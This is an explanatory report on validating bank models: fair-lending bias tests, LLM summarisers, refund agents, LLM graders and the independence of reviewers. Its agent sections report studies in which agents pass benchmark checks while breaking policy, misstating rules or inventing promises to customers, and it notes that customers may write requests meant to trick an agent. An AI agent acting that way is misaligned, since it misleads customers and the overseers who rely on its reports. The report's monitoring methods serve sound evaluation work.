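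Supporters of disparate-impact rules told the CFPB that the rules are especially important for AI, because intentional discrimination is hard to establish when an automated model makes the decision. A bank can also search for a less discriminatory model without considering intent. If two models predict default equally well, it can choose the one that refuses fewer people from a protected group. Lenders may also gain customers. Rouzer cites an estimate that US financial institutions would earn $2 billion more a year if they served Black customers at the same rate as white ones.

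The main objection is that a lender can't search for such a model without looking at race. The CFPB argues that the threat of liability pushes lenders to balance approvals between groups, which could be unlawful discrimination, and discourages them from trying new methods. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association makes a similar argument in its suit. The association also says that plaintiffs can rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and that its members will have to keep paying for tests. No judge had ruled on the suit when Romero wrote in September.

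The example partly supports this objection, since under the mild penalty the bank approves 90 more people from the smaller group and 90 fewer from the larger one. This trade-off arises because the bank fixed the number of loans. It could instead approve the extra 90 without refusing anyone else, and some commenters told the CFPB that credit is not zero-sum.

The objection is strongest against a lower cut-off for one race, which treats applicants differently because of their race. It is weakest against removing a useless input, because the bank still applies the same rule to everyone, even if it noticed the input by comparing groups. The training penalty falls between the two, because it uses information about race to shape the model, although the model is never given an applicant's race.

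A sensible standard would require the bank to search for alternative versions of the model and give a written reason for its choice. It would not require the bank to adopt the version with the smallest gap between groups, but a bank that kept the more unequal of two equally accurate models would have to explain why.

### What Earnest had not tested or recorded

The Earnest case shows what can happen when a lender has no such record. *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, alleges among other things that the company never tested its models for disparate impact. Under Earnest's own policy, its compliance officer should have received written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending rules. According to the Attorney General, the officer never received one.

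The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to reproduce earlier lending decisions, which had depended on underwriters' discretion. Even if validators had found that such a model matched past decisions almost perfectly, that would not have shown whether those decisions were fair.

Earnest settled for $2.5 million without admitting the allegations, so no court ruled on them. It agreed to test its models for fair lending every year and to keep an inventory of their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. It must keep records of its lending decisions for four years. For each application, it must also keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, the decision, any price offered and the loan's repayment history.

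With those records, an outsider could repeat most of the comparisons described above. The list doesn't mention applicants' race, though, so the outsider might still have to estimate it. The settlement also sets no minimum adverse impact ratio and doesn't require a search for less discriminatory models.

### Testing LLMs for bias

An LLM can read names, addresses and personal letters, so it may respond to a protected characteristic that no developer chose as an input. Auditors usually test for this with paired applications. Arcuschin and colleagues used this method and found that a sentence about religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 percentage points.

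The adverse impact ratio would miss this effect, which the paired test detected. If the model approved 60% of applications without the sentence and 63.7% with it, the ratio would be 0.94, well above 0.8. Religion is a prohibited basis for credit decisions. Paired tests check for different treatment, so they remain relevant to federal law even without the effects test.

The bank could test its file summariser by giving it 500 loan files twice, once with a name typical of ethnic group A and once with a name typical of group B. Suppose the summary omits the applicant's second income only under the group A name in 12 files and only under the group B name in 30. If the names made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Names can also suggest age or social class, so validators should use many names for each group before attributing the result to ethnicity.

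Name swaps detect only bias triggered by the applicant's name. If the summariser describes part-time work unfavourably for everyone, it will pass every name swap but may still harm more women than men. To detect this, the bank has to compare loan officers' decisions between groups.

The summariser might also fall outside Colorado's new law, which, according to Goodwin, exempts summarisation tools that present information for human review. The exemption makes sense if officers check the original documents, but if they don't, an income missing from the summary can decide the application.

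Mondaq's *Guidance for Employers on Algorithmic Discrimination in New Jersey* describes an ongoing lawsuit against the software company Workday, in which a job applicant alleges that its screening tools discriminated by race. An employer or bank that buys such a tool should test it on its own applicants, since the supplier's results may come from a different population and a different cut-off.

### Results apply to particular groups and decisions

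A model can pass bias tests for each group separately and still disadvantage people in a particular combination of groups. Suppose the bank approves 66% of older men and younger women, but only 44% of older women and younger men. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 55% for men, women, older applicants and younger applicants alike. The adverse impact ratio is 1 by sex and by age, but 0.67 across the four smaller groups. Validators can test such combinations, though each extra division leaves fewer applicants in each group and produces more false alarms.

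The result also covers only the decision that validators examined. Equal approval rates don't rule out higher interest rates for one group, or advertising that never reaches that group. A good result on the loan-default model's automatic decisions is not evidence about the applications that loan officers decide.

The result of a bias test can also go out of date. Earnest's settlement requires the company to identify events that call for extra tests between the annual ones, and suggests model updates, new models and credible complaints from employees. A change in the applicants should count too. For example, if the bank starts advertising in a new region, its approval ratio can fall from 0.85 to 0.75 even if the model hasn't changed.

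## Validating generative AI and agents

Validators could test the loan-default model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did. The file summariser and the refund agent are harder to test, and US banks have to choose their own methods for them because the 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

A summary has no single correct version. Two loan officers could summarise the same file in different words and both be accurate, while a third could write only true sentences but leave out a missed payment. An LLM's output also varies because it usually picks each word partly at random, so the same file can produce a good summary on one run and a poor one on the next. The loan-default model takes a fixed list of inputs, but customers can write anything in a refund request, including text meant to trick the agent, so no test set can cover every request. The bank doesn't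 own the LLM behind either system, so the supplier may change it after validators finish testing.

### Testing the whole system

Suppliers often cite benchmark scores as evidence that an LLM is good. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), by Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues at the consulting firm Prometeia, argues that banks should not approve a financial LLM system on benchmark performance alone. The LLM is only one part of the system. Other parts read and search documents, build the prompt, call tools and pass difficult cases to staff, and a failure in any of them can produce a bad result even if the LLM is excellent.

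Suppose the summariser's document-reading service gets every figure right in 97% of files, its search step finds all the relevant pages in 95%, and the LLM correctly summarises what it receives in 98%. If the errors are independent, about 90% of summaries are right (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98). A benchmark of the LLM alone would give a score close to 98%.

Payzun and colleagues divide validation into five areas: data, model design, performance, use and governance, and IT implementation. For the summariser, validators would ask whether the test files resemble real ones, whether the design suits the task, how often the summaries are right, whether officers check the originals, and whether the system still works on the busiest day of the month. A strong result in one area can't make up for a failure in another. For example, accurate summaries don't help an officer if they arrive after the decision.

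They also want banks to define acceptable and unsafe outputs before choosing any measures. This partly solves the lack of a single right answer. Validators can't list every good summary, but they can check whether each one includes all sources of income and all missed payments, and whether it contains any figure that isn't in the file. They should report these results separately, because an average can hide an important failure. A summariser that scores 99% for tone and 90% for missed payments averages 94.5%.

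The paper draws on experience validating such systems for financial institutions but reports no measurements. Other researchers have measured how much a test can miss if it checks only the final output, particularly for agents.

### From the final reply to the full trace

A trace records everything an agent did on a case, including each tool call and its result. Payzun and colleagues describe four levels of evidence, and the table applies them to the refund agent.

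| Level | What validators examine | Example of a fault they could find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The customer's request and the final reply | The agent refuses a refund the customer is plainly owed |
| Grey-box | Also some internal information, such as the passages the agent retrieved or a summary of its tool calls | The agent relied on last year's fee schedule |
| White-box | The full trace, including the details of each tool call | The agent paid a refund without checking eligibility |
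| Ablation and replay | Reruns of the same case with one part of the system changed | The search tool, not the LLM, caused the error |

"White-box" here means that validators can see the agent's actions. They don't need to see inside the LLM.

Replay helps a bank decide what to fix. If the summariser leaves out a second income, validators can rerun it with the correct payslip text. If the income now appears in the summary, the document-reading service was probably at fault, and switching to a better LLM would not have helped.

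Some tests of agents check the result of a task rather than the agent's text. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, compares the database at the end of a task with the state it should be in. This gives a clear pass or fail, but an agent can pass while breaking the rules, for example by refunding the correct amount before verifying the customer's identity.

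*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such cases in τ-bench runs by three LLMs. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27–78% of the recorded successes involved a violation, such as misstating a policy to the customer. GPT-5 graded the runs and was also one of the three models tested, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A manual review of 131 cases also found faults in τ-bench, including contradictory scoring.

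*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in simulated business software. Across 16 agent systems, 650 runs passed a check of the agent's reply but failed a stricter evaluation that also covered its actions. The strongest system's replies passed 92.3% of the time. On tasks where the check of actions applied, the agents' actions passed only 70.3–89.8% of the time, depending on the system.

The experiment closest to the refund agent is in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026). A script handled refund requests correctly at a simulated support desk. Mohammadi then inserted a single fault, such as a skipped eligibility check, into some runs, so the right verdict on every run was known in advance. The final set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones.

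An LLM that saw only the request and the reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged 33% of the clean ones. For four of the six types of fault, the reply was identical to the one in the clean run, so the LLM could not tell the two runs apart. When the same LLM saw the whole trace and had instructions to check each step, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the clean runs.

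But it caught only nine of the 50 runs in which the agent invented a promise to the customer. A simple program with eight fixed rules caught every fault except these 50 and the cases in which the agent called the wrong tool. The bank could therefore use fixed rules to check amounts and required steps, an LLM to review the trace, and a separate check of every promise in the reply. Better still, the payment system could block any refund that lacks a recorded eligibility check.

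Mohammadi recommends reporting the rate at which a grader flags faulty runs minus the rate at which it flags clean versions of the same runs. This exposes graders that flag almost everything. A smaller LLM in the experiment flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 clean ones, so its verdicts were useless for telling them apart. The faults were artificial, and a real agent will have a different mix, but a bank can still copy the method by planting faults in its own agent's traces.

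### Using another LLM as the grader

If an officer needs ten minutes to check a summary against the loan file, checking 2,000 summaries takes more than 330 hours. Banks and researchers therefore often use a second LLM as a grader. This is much cheaper, but the grader has its own biases.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs summarise 200 news articles and four LLMs choose the better summary from each pair. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the judging LLM reached a decision. When the researchers held all summaries to a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57%.

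The order of the summaries then became the main problem. When the graders had to choose a winner, swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict in 24–53% of pairs, depending on the grader and the layout of the prompt. In most settings, the graders favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Allowing ties and having the graders assess each criterion before deciding reduced disagreements between the two orders by 44–65%.

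Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that order had almost no effect on five graders, but this study tested something different from Zarei and colleagues'. Soumik used pairs of identical answers and let the graders call a tie, while Zarei and colleagues found the large effects with different summaries and a forced choice. Soumik's measure also subtracts preferences for the second answer from preferences for the first, so a grader that picked positions at random would score zero.

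Formatting had a much larger effect in Soumik's tests, where four of the five graders strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. If the bank's developers add headings to the summaries, the grader's scores may rise even though the summaries still omit the missed payments.

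Different graders can also produce different rankings. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), four LLMs graded work on capital-markets documents. Two ranked Claude Sonnet first, one ranked Claude Opus first, and GPT-5.5 ranked itself first. If a bank had used only one of these graders, its choice of model could have depended on which one it used.

More specific instructions can bring an LLM grader's scores closer in line with those of human experts. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, a detailed scoring guide raised the correlation between the two from 0.20 to 0.63. The human graders' correlation with the lead expert was 0.97, so the LLM was still a poor substitute for them.

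For other tasks, experts disagree with each other. *ICBCBench* (2026) reports that LLM graders agreed with financial experts on 72.9% of comparisons between research reports, and that the experts agreed with each other on 71.1%. It concludes that the graders are highly reliable. A more cautious reading is that nobody ranks such reports very consistently, so a bank should ask narrower questions, such as whether a report gives the right debt figure.

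### Calibrating the grader against experts

A bank can measure a grader's errors by having experts check some of the same outputs, and then correct the grader's overall score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the calculation. It needs the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad outputs it fails. Then

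true share of good outputs = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose loan officers check 200 summaries and find 150 accurate and 50 with a serious error. The grader passes 135 of the accurate ones, a sensitivity of 90%, and fails 35 of the faulty ones, a specificity of 70%. It then grades 10,000 new summaries and passes 84% of them. Corrected for the grader's errors, the estimated share of accurate summaries is (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 90%. At that rate, the grader would pass 8,100 of 9,000 accurate summaries and 300 of 1,000 faulty ones, for a total of 8,400.

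The raw score understated the summariser's accuracy here, but with the same sensitivity and specificity it would overstate any true accuracy below 75%.

The corrected figure is also less precise than a test on 10,000 summaries might suggest. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for the true share of accurate summaries runs from about 83% to 99%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 summaries the officers checked, so grading another 90,000 with the LLM would barely narrow the interval. If the officers added 450 accurate summaries to their sample and the grader did equally well on them, the interval would shrink to about nine percentage points.

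Real graders make these errors too. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The two agreed on 88.3% of answers, but the grader passed 62.1% and the humans 72.0%. The grader failed 15% of the answers the humans accepted, often because they were correct but incomplete, and passed only about 3% of those the humans rejected. This strictness may suit a bank that fears missed errors. The agreement rate alone would not have shown that the grader was strict, because a lenient grader could have the same rate.

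An LLM grader's calibration on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models made the better model look like the worse one, with apparent confidence.

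The bank is at risk if an update to the summariser's LLM makes its mistakes more convincing. Suppose the share of accurate summaries falls from 90% to 85%, and the grader catches only 50% of the faulty ones instead of 70%. If the grader still passes 90% of the accurate ones, it would pass 76.5% + 7.5% = 84% of all summaries, the same as before, even though the number of faulty summaries had risen by half. Officers therefore need to label a new sample after each major update.

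### Asking the same question many times

Because outputs vary, validators can learn little from a single run about how a system usually behaves. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) proposes running the same prompt many times, each in a new session, grouping answers that mean the same thing, and recording how often each group occurs. Validators can then change the prompt or add a control, repeat the runs, and compare the two sets of frequencies.

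One way to compare them is the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of answer *i* before and after the change. Suppose an LLM rates a borrower as medium risk in 90 of 100 runs and high risk in 10. After a small change to the prompt, the split is 70 to 30. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.2, which means that a fifth of the probability has moved to a different answer. Two batches of 100 runs from an unchanged system would typically differ by about 0.03 through chance.

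The distance doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. It would also be 0.2 if the split went from 70–30 to 90–10. Validators therefore need to report how often the harmful answer occurs and, if they can, multiply that by its cost.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino tried the method on a similar task, classifying the risk of a borrower who earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 a year on debts and had missed no payments. The prompt included the classification rules, under which debt payments between 30% and 50% of income meant medium risk. This borrower's payments were 40% of income, so the correct answer was clearly medium. The researchers tested five wordings of the question on a small Gemini model, with 100 runs each at three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is).

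Some runs rated the borrower as high risk, and how often depended strongly on the prompt's wording. Asking the model to review the ratio wasn't enough to fix the problem, and some such changes made the results worse. One prompt asked for an explanation, and some of the answers to it began with "High risk" but gave the correct rating later. The answers to that prompt were always right when scored in full, but not when scored on the first line alone. A bank whose software reads only the first line would treat the borrower as high risk in those cases, so validators should score the part of the answer that the next system uses.

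Validators should also deliver instructions exactly as the live system will. In another experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino told the model that the user disliked a certain music album and then asked for the best album ever. When the two messages were separate, the model still recommended the disliked album in 4% of runs at the higher temperatures. When both were in a single prompt, it never did in 300 runs. The refund agent could likewise ignore an instruction never to discuss other customers' accounts if validators test the instruction in one place and developers put it in another.

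Repeated runs also show whether an agent does a task reliably. In tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of attempts at retail tasks, but in all four attempts on only 58% of the tasks. A bank handling similar requests from many customers should consider both figures, because the second shows how often the result may depend on luck.

### When identical outputs are useful evidence

Some banks may want an LLM to give the same output every time, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested whether five models could do this on three tasks: answering questions about company filings, writing structured client summaries and turning questions into database queries. They ran each model on each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, 480 runs in total.

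Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave identical outputs in all 16 runs of every task at a temperature of zero, a setting that should remove the randomness in choosing words. GPT-OSS-120B, with 120 billion parameters, had a consistency rate of only 12.5%, or two runs in 16. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated financial work better than large ones.

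Sixteen runs are enough to show a large difference but not to measure it precisely. The 95% interval for the large model is 3.5–36.0%, and a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. The study included only one model of that size, so it can't establish that size caused the difference. Khatchadourian and Franco work for IBM, which makes one of the two small models that scored 100%.

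They also cite evidence for a different explanation. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs of a 235-billion-parameter model at zero temperature. It traced the variation mainly to servers processing requests in batches of different sizes, and showed that different software could remove it. If that explanation also applies to GPT-OSS-120B, a bank could fix the problem without switching to a smaller model.

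Identical outputs can also be wrong, and Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness. A summariser that always leaves out the second income would score 100%. An exact comparison would also fail a summariser for changing "monthly salary" to "salary per month", a difference that wouldn't matter to an officer. Comparing the facts is more useful. The study also compared citations and figures, but its 5% tolerance for figures would treat incomes of $48,000 and $50,000 as the same, which could matter to an applicant near a cut-off.

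Consistency is most valuable for reducing the number of runs that other tests require. If the system always gives the same answer to the same file, validators need to run each file only once and can use the rest of their budget to test new files.

### What it means to find no errors

If validators check the agent's full traces for 300 randomly chosen refund requests and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For an agent that handles 30,000 requests a year, a rate near 1% would mean about 300 serious errors a year.

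If *n* cases contain no errors, the bank can rule out error rates above approximately 3/*n*. It needs about 3,000 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. The agent receives about 30,000 requests in a year.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If validators write 30 requests and reword each one ten times, the 300 results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases would, and 30 cases without an error are still consistent with an error rate of almost 10%. Running one request 300 times helps measure how much the responses vary, but it provides evidence about only that request.

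It also assumes that the validators notice every error. If an LLM checks the traces and catches only 70% of serious errors, 300 cases without a flag are consistent with a serious-error rate of about 1.4%. The grader's own error rate is also uncertain. Mohammadi's step-by-step grader raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi points out that if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, a grader with that false-alarm rate would be wrong about almost half of the runs it flagged.

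Random samples contain few examples of rare situations. If 2% of requests concern the account of someone who has died, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if the system handles all six correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for such requests is 39%. Validators can separately test another 300 requests of this kind, where mistakes may do the most harm. If they find no errors, the bound falls to 1%.

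A random sample of requests cannot give a reliable upper limit on how often deliberate attacks will succeed. A wording that tricks the agent may not appear in a year of past requests, then appear in hundreds once customers share it online. Validators have to search for such wordings, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The bank therefore also needs limits outside the LLM, such as the payment system's $10,000 daily cap on refunds.

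### Testing a model the bank has bought

Most of these tests need only the system's inputs and outputs, so a bank can run them without the LLM's code or training data. It can sample answers repeatedly, swap names or other details, compare summaries with the original files and try to trick the agent. However, Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that a bank using a closed model through a supplier's interface can't verify that repeated runs are independent.

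The bank's access to an agent's trace depends on whether it bought the whole agent or only the LLM. If it built the refund agent itself around a supplier's LLM, it can record every tool call, because the calls pass through its own systems. If it bought the whole agent as part of a customer-service package, the supplier may hold the trace. The bank can still compare each request with its payment records, which would reveal a refund of the wrong amount but might not reveal a skipped eligibility check.

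The bank usually can't find out whether an LLM saw the test questions in training, which is a good reason to distrust high scores on public benchmarks. Zarei and colleagues reduced this risk by using news articles published after the models' training data ended. The bank's recent loan files are an even better source because they have never been published, as long as the bank doesn't let the supplier train on them.

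A supplier's documentation can help validators decide what to test. It might cover which languages the supplier tested, what the model does badly and when its training data ends. If the supplier tested the model mainly on English documents and 15% of the bank's payslips are in Spanish, validators should test extra Spanish payslips. The documentation can also include information that testing outputs can't reveal, such as how long the supplier keeps the bank's data.

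The supplier's test results are weaker evidence than the bank's own, partly because the supplier chose which ones to publish. The bank can treat them as claims to check. Suppose the supplier reports that its LLM extracts figures with 98% accuracy, and validators find 15 errors in 300 of the bank's files. The error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%, so the supplier's 2% error rate doesn't hold for this bank's documents.

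### Keeping a version and testing its replacement

With version pinning, the supplier continues to provide a specific version of an LLM so that the bank can keep using the one it tested. Without it, validators may finish a report on a version that no longer exists.

But pinning can't keep everything fixed. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, and the software that runs an LLM can change while the LLM stays the same. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a September 2025 report by Anthropic that a fault in the software that picks Claude's words had caused odd outputs, but only at certain batch sizes. Such a fault could affect a pinned version too. The bank should regularly rerun a small set of fixed cases, even when the supplier has announced no change.

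Payzun and colleagues would treat a new LLM, prompt, search tool or safety filter as a controlled change that triggers new tests. The tests should cover cases the old version handled well, its known failures and the situations with the highest risk. A newer LLM may score better on benchmarks but call tools less reliably or refuse different requests.

Validators should compare the old and new versions of an agent case by case. Suppose the old version of a bank's refund agent makes serious errors in 25 of 500 test cases and the new one in 22. The total has barely changed, but the new version has fixed 15 of the old errors and made 12 new ones. Validators should read all 12. If four of them are refunds to the wrong person's account, the bank should reject the update despite the lower total. Validators should also run the old version twice to see how many cases change from right to wrong by chance,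 as some will.

A test set becomes less informative as developers tune the agent to pass it. If they adjust the prompt until all 500 cases pass, the agent may still do no better on new cases than it did before. Validators can keep a separate set of cases that developers never see and replace some of them each time they use it. They should also keep the grader's version fixed. If the bank changes the grader and the agent in the same month, it can't tell which one caused a change in the score.

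Before the new version handles real refunds, the bank can run it in shadow mode, where it processes live requests but its decisions have no effect. At 30,000 requests a year, collecting 1,000 cases takes about 12 days. The bank can then let the new version decide a small share of requests before switching completely.

All this takes time, and OSFI allows no grace period for suppliers' updates. If retesting takes six weeks and the supplier gives 30 days' notice before retiring the old version, the bank must either run an agent it hasn't validated or switch it off. The bank should negotiate a longer notice period before signing the contract.

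## Independent review and what it has found

Every test described so far depends on someone deciding how closely to look and what to do about the result. When validators checked the loan-default model on borrowers under 25 with short credit histories, they found 54 defaults where the model had predicted 36. One reviewer might stop the bank from using the model for that group, while another might note a small calibration problem and approve the model. An outsider who sees only the approval can't tell how strict the reviewer was.

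Suppose 20% of the models that developers submit have a serious fault. A careful reviewer with no stake in the result approves 95% of the sound models and 30% of the faulty ones, so about 7% of the approved models are faulty. A less careful reviewer, who gets a bonus when models launch on time, approves 99% of the sound models and 90% of the faulty ones. About 19% of the models this reviewer approves are faulty, so approval is hardly evidence of soundness. About 71% of the models this reviewer rejects are faulty, so a rejection is still evidence of a fault.

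### Incentives, competence and influence

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that effective challenge to a model depends on the reviewer's incentives, competence and influence.

Suppose the validators of the loan-default model report to the head of consumer lending, who has promised to launch it by June. Even if nobody tells them to approve it, they may stop searching after the first good result, or accept the developers' first explanation for the extra defaults among young borrowers. The regulators suggested tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews. This is hard to do well, because paying for each weakness found will produce a long list of trivial ones.

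Independent validators may lack the right skills. A validator who has spent ten years on credit scorecards might read the refund agent's replies without asking for its traces. Mohammadi's experiment showed that many faults leave the reply unchanged, so this validator would miss them even in an honest review. Validators also need to know the business. One who doesn't know that branches reschedule loans before they are 90 days late won't question the definition of default.

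Validators can also find a real problem and fail to get it fixed. Suppose they report that the file summariser leaves out second incomes, but its owner puts the repair in next year's budget and officers go on using it. The regulators wanted validators to have explicit authority to take such problems to senior managers, and to report to someone with enough standing to get the problems fixed in time.

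The bank's records can help distinguish these problems. Validators who lack skill or the will to criticise will record few findings, while those who lack influence will record plenty, many of them old and still open.

### Separate reporting lines or rigorous reviews

In 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other agencies replaced the 2011 advice on reporting lines, pay and authority with the view that the quality of validation depends on rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure". This is a smaller change than it sounds, although Orrick calls it a notable shift. The new text still describes effective challenge as the work of people independent enough to stay objective, and it lists misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a possible conflict of interest. The 2011 text had also described independence as "not an end in itself".

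The argument for separating validation from development is that people find it hard to criticise their own work or their manager's. Alaghmandan and Streltchenko want validation teams to take no part in owning, developing or using a model. An outsider can also check reporting lines before anything goes wrong, whereas it may take years to find out whether the reviews were rigorous. A bank under pressure to launch a product can easily persuade itself that an informal review was rigorous enough.

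Separating reviewers from developers can leave the reviewers knowing too little about the model. A bank may have only four people who understand how its refund agent works, all of them on the team that built it. If a separate department can't read the agent's traces, its review will delay approval without providing a meaningful check. A small bank may not have enough specialists for two teams, and may do better to exchange reviewers with another department or hire an outside firm for its riskiest models.

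Both arguments are sound. Separating validators from developers reduces one cause of bad reviews, and a bank that gives it up should have to show what replaces it. But the bank's actual goal is rigour, some of which it can measure. It could submit a model with a known fault, such as leaked account balances, for review without telling the validators about the fault. If a separate team misses the fault in eight of ten such trials and a team closer to the developers misses it in two, the bank's confidence in separate reporting lines is misplaced. Counting how many real models each team has changed is a weaker test, because a team that receives better models will have less to change.

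### What the European Central Bank found

Regulators sometimes recheck models that have already passed a bank's own review. The largest published example comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's biggest banks. In 2016 it began examining the models those banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Most covered credit models, and some also covered changes awaiting approval.

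These models affect a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets multiplied by weights that rise with their estimated risk. If €100 million of loans have a weight of 50%, they count as €50 million. The basic minimum capital requirement is 8% of that amount, so the bank needs €4 million of capital against them. A model that understates risk therefore lets the bank hold less capital.

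The ECB recorded more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30% of them highly severe. It estimated that its restrictions and the model changes it approved during the review would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a capital ratio of 8%, that is about €22 billion of extra capital. The effect varied widely, with a median increase of 10% per investigation and an average of 26%. The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using their models, though some only with restrictions.

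Several investigations found banks using a plausible but incorrect calculation of long-run default risk that a reviewer could miss. The rules require banks to average the default rates of individual years. Some banks instead divided the total number of defaults by the sum of the yearly numbers of borrowers. In the ECB's illustration, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while its yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The average of the seven rates is 3.1%, but the incorrect method gives 280 / 10,300, or 2.7%, because it gives the most weight to the later years, when the bank was larger and times were better. A validator who reran the bank's code would also get 2.7%, so even a perfect replication would not reveal the error.

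The ECB separately reviewed general practices at 55 banks. Internal validation accounted for 14 of the 45 formal findings, more than any other topic. Validators often lacked suitable analyses or numerical limits for back-testing, ranking ability and stability. Some banks had not made their validators properly independent, and some internal audit teams were short of staff or skills. Few of the banks had a comprehensive framework for model risk.

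Some of the 5,800 findings arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently or given little guidance, and others concerned missing documentation, so the total is not a count of wrong predictions. The 12% rise in risk-weighted assets partly reflects floors and other cautious adjustments that the ECB used where it could not measure the error, so it does not show that the old figures were 12% too low. Caution can lead to overestimates of risk, as it did in the later European data that Casellina and colleagues studied.

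The review also can't show how much good internal validation does. Outsiders see the errors that validators missed or failed to get fixed, but not those that validators caught beforehand. A bank with 30 findings might have had 35 or 300 without its validators. The ECB thought that governance and validation explained less of the difference between banks' figures than modelling choices did, though it said this was impossible to demonstrate.

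### When a lower estimate saves money

Studies of banks' risk estimates come closer to isolating the effect of incentives. From 2007, German banks could use their own estimates of default risk to set their capital requirements if supervisors approved the models. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans where a lower estimate reduced its capital requirement and others where it did not.

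*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared 45 banks' estimates, from 2008 to 2012, of the chance that a company would default within a year. Estimates for the same company in the same year should have been similar, but they were 22–29% lower where they determined the bank's capital requirement. If one bank put a company's risk at 1%, a bank that stood to save capital would typically put it at 0.71–0.78%.

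This design avoids the problem that made the example bank's 230 defaults inconclusive. A recession can push one year's defaults above a sound estimate, but it can't explain why two banks disagree about the same company. The lower estimates, which were for loans where the estimates set capital, were also below actual default rates in all five years. For the other loans, estimates roughly matched defaults in 2008 and were somewhat too high afterwards. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised required capital for the first group by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

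Banks had to use these models internally for at least three years before approval and validate them every year afterwards. The models ranked borrowers better than those used for the other loans, so a validator who looked only at AUC would have preferred the biased models. The banks charged higher average interest rates on the loans they rated as safer, 8.8% against 7.9%, which suggests they knew about the risk.

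Estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly once a model had approval, so there is little sign that banks simply lowered their old estimates. The bias was larger in new lending. By 2010, estimates for loans granted in the year after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than those for loans granted the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They say their paper is not about outright fraud. The practical lesson for validators is to test recent loans separately, because good results on old loans can hide a problem that began with the incentive.

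Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared risk estimates by 15 large banks operating in the United States. Their data covered 14,870 syndicated loans (loans that several banks share) from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median estimate of the banks reporting on it. One bank's estimates of default risk averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

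Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a default risk estimate 0.07 percentage points lower. The pattern also appeared within the same bank as its capital changed, and it was stronger for large loans and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Plosser and Santos considered whether weakly capitalised banks were more tolerant of risk or picked loans they thought were safe, but neither explanation fitted all the results. They did not compare the estimates with later defaults, so they can't say which banks' estimates were right.

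Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks also disagreed widely about the same loans, but only a few gave systematically high or low estimates of default risk. Most of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in data and method, which independent review would help with even if every bank were trying to be accurate.

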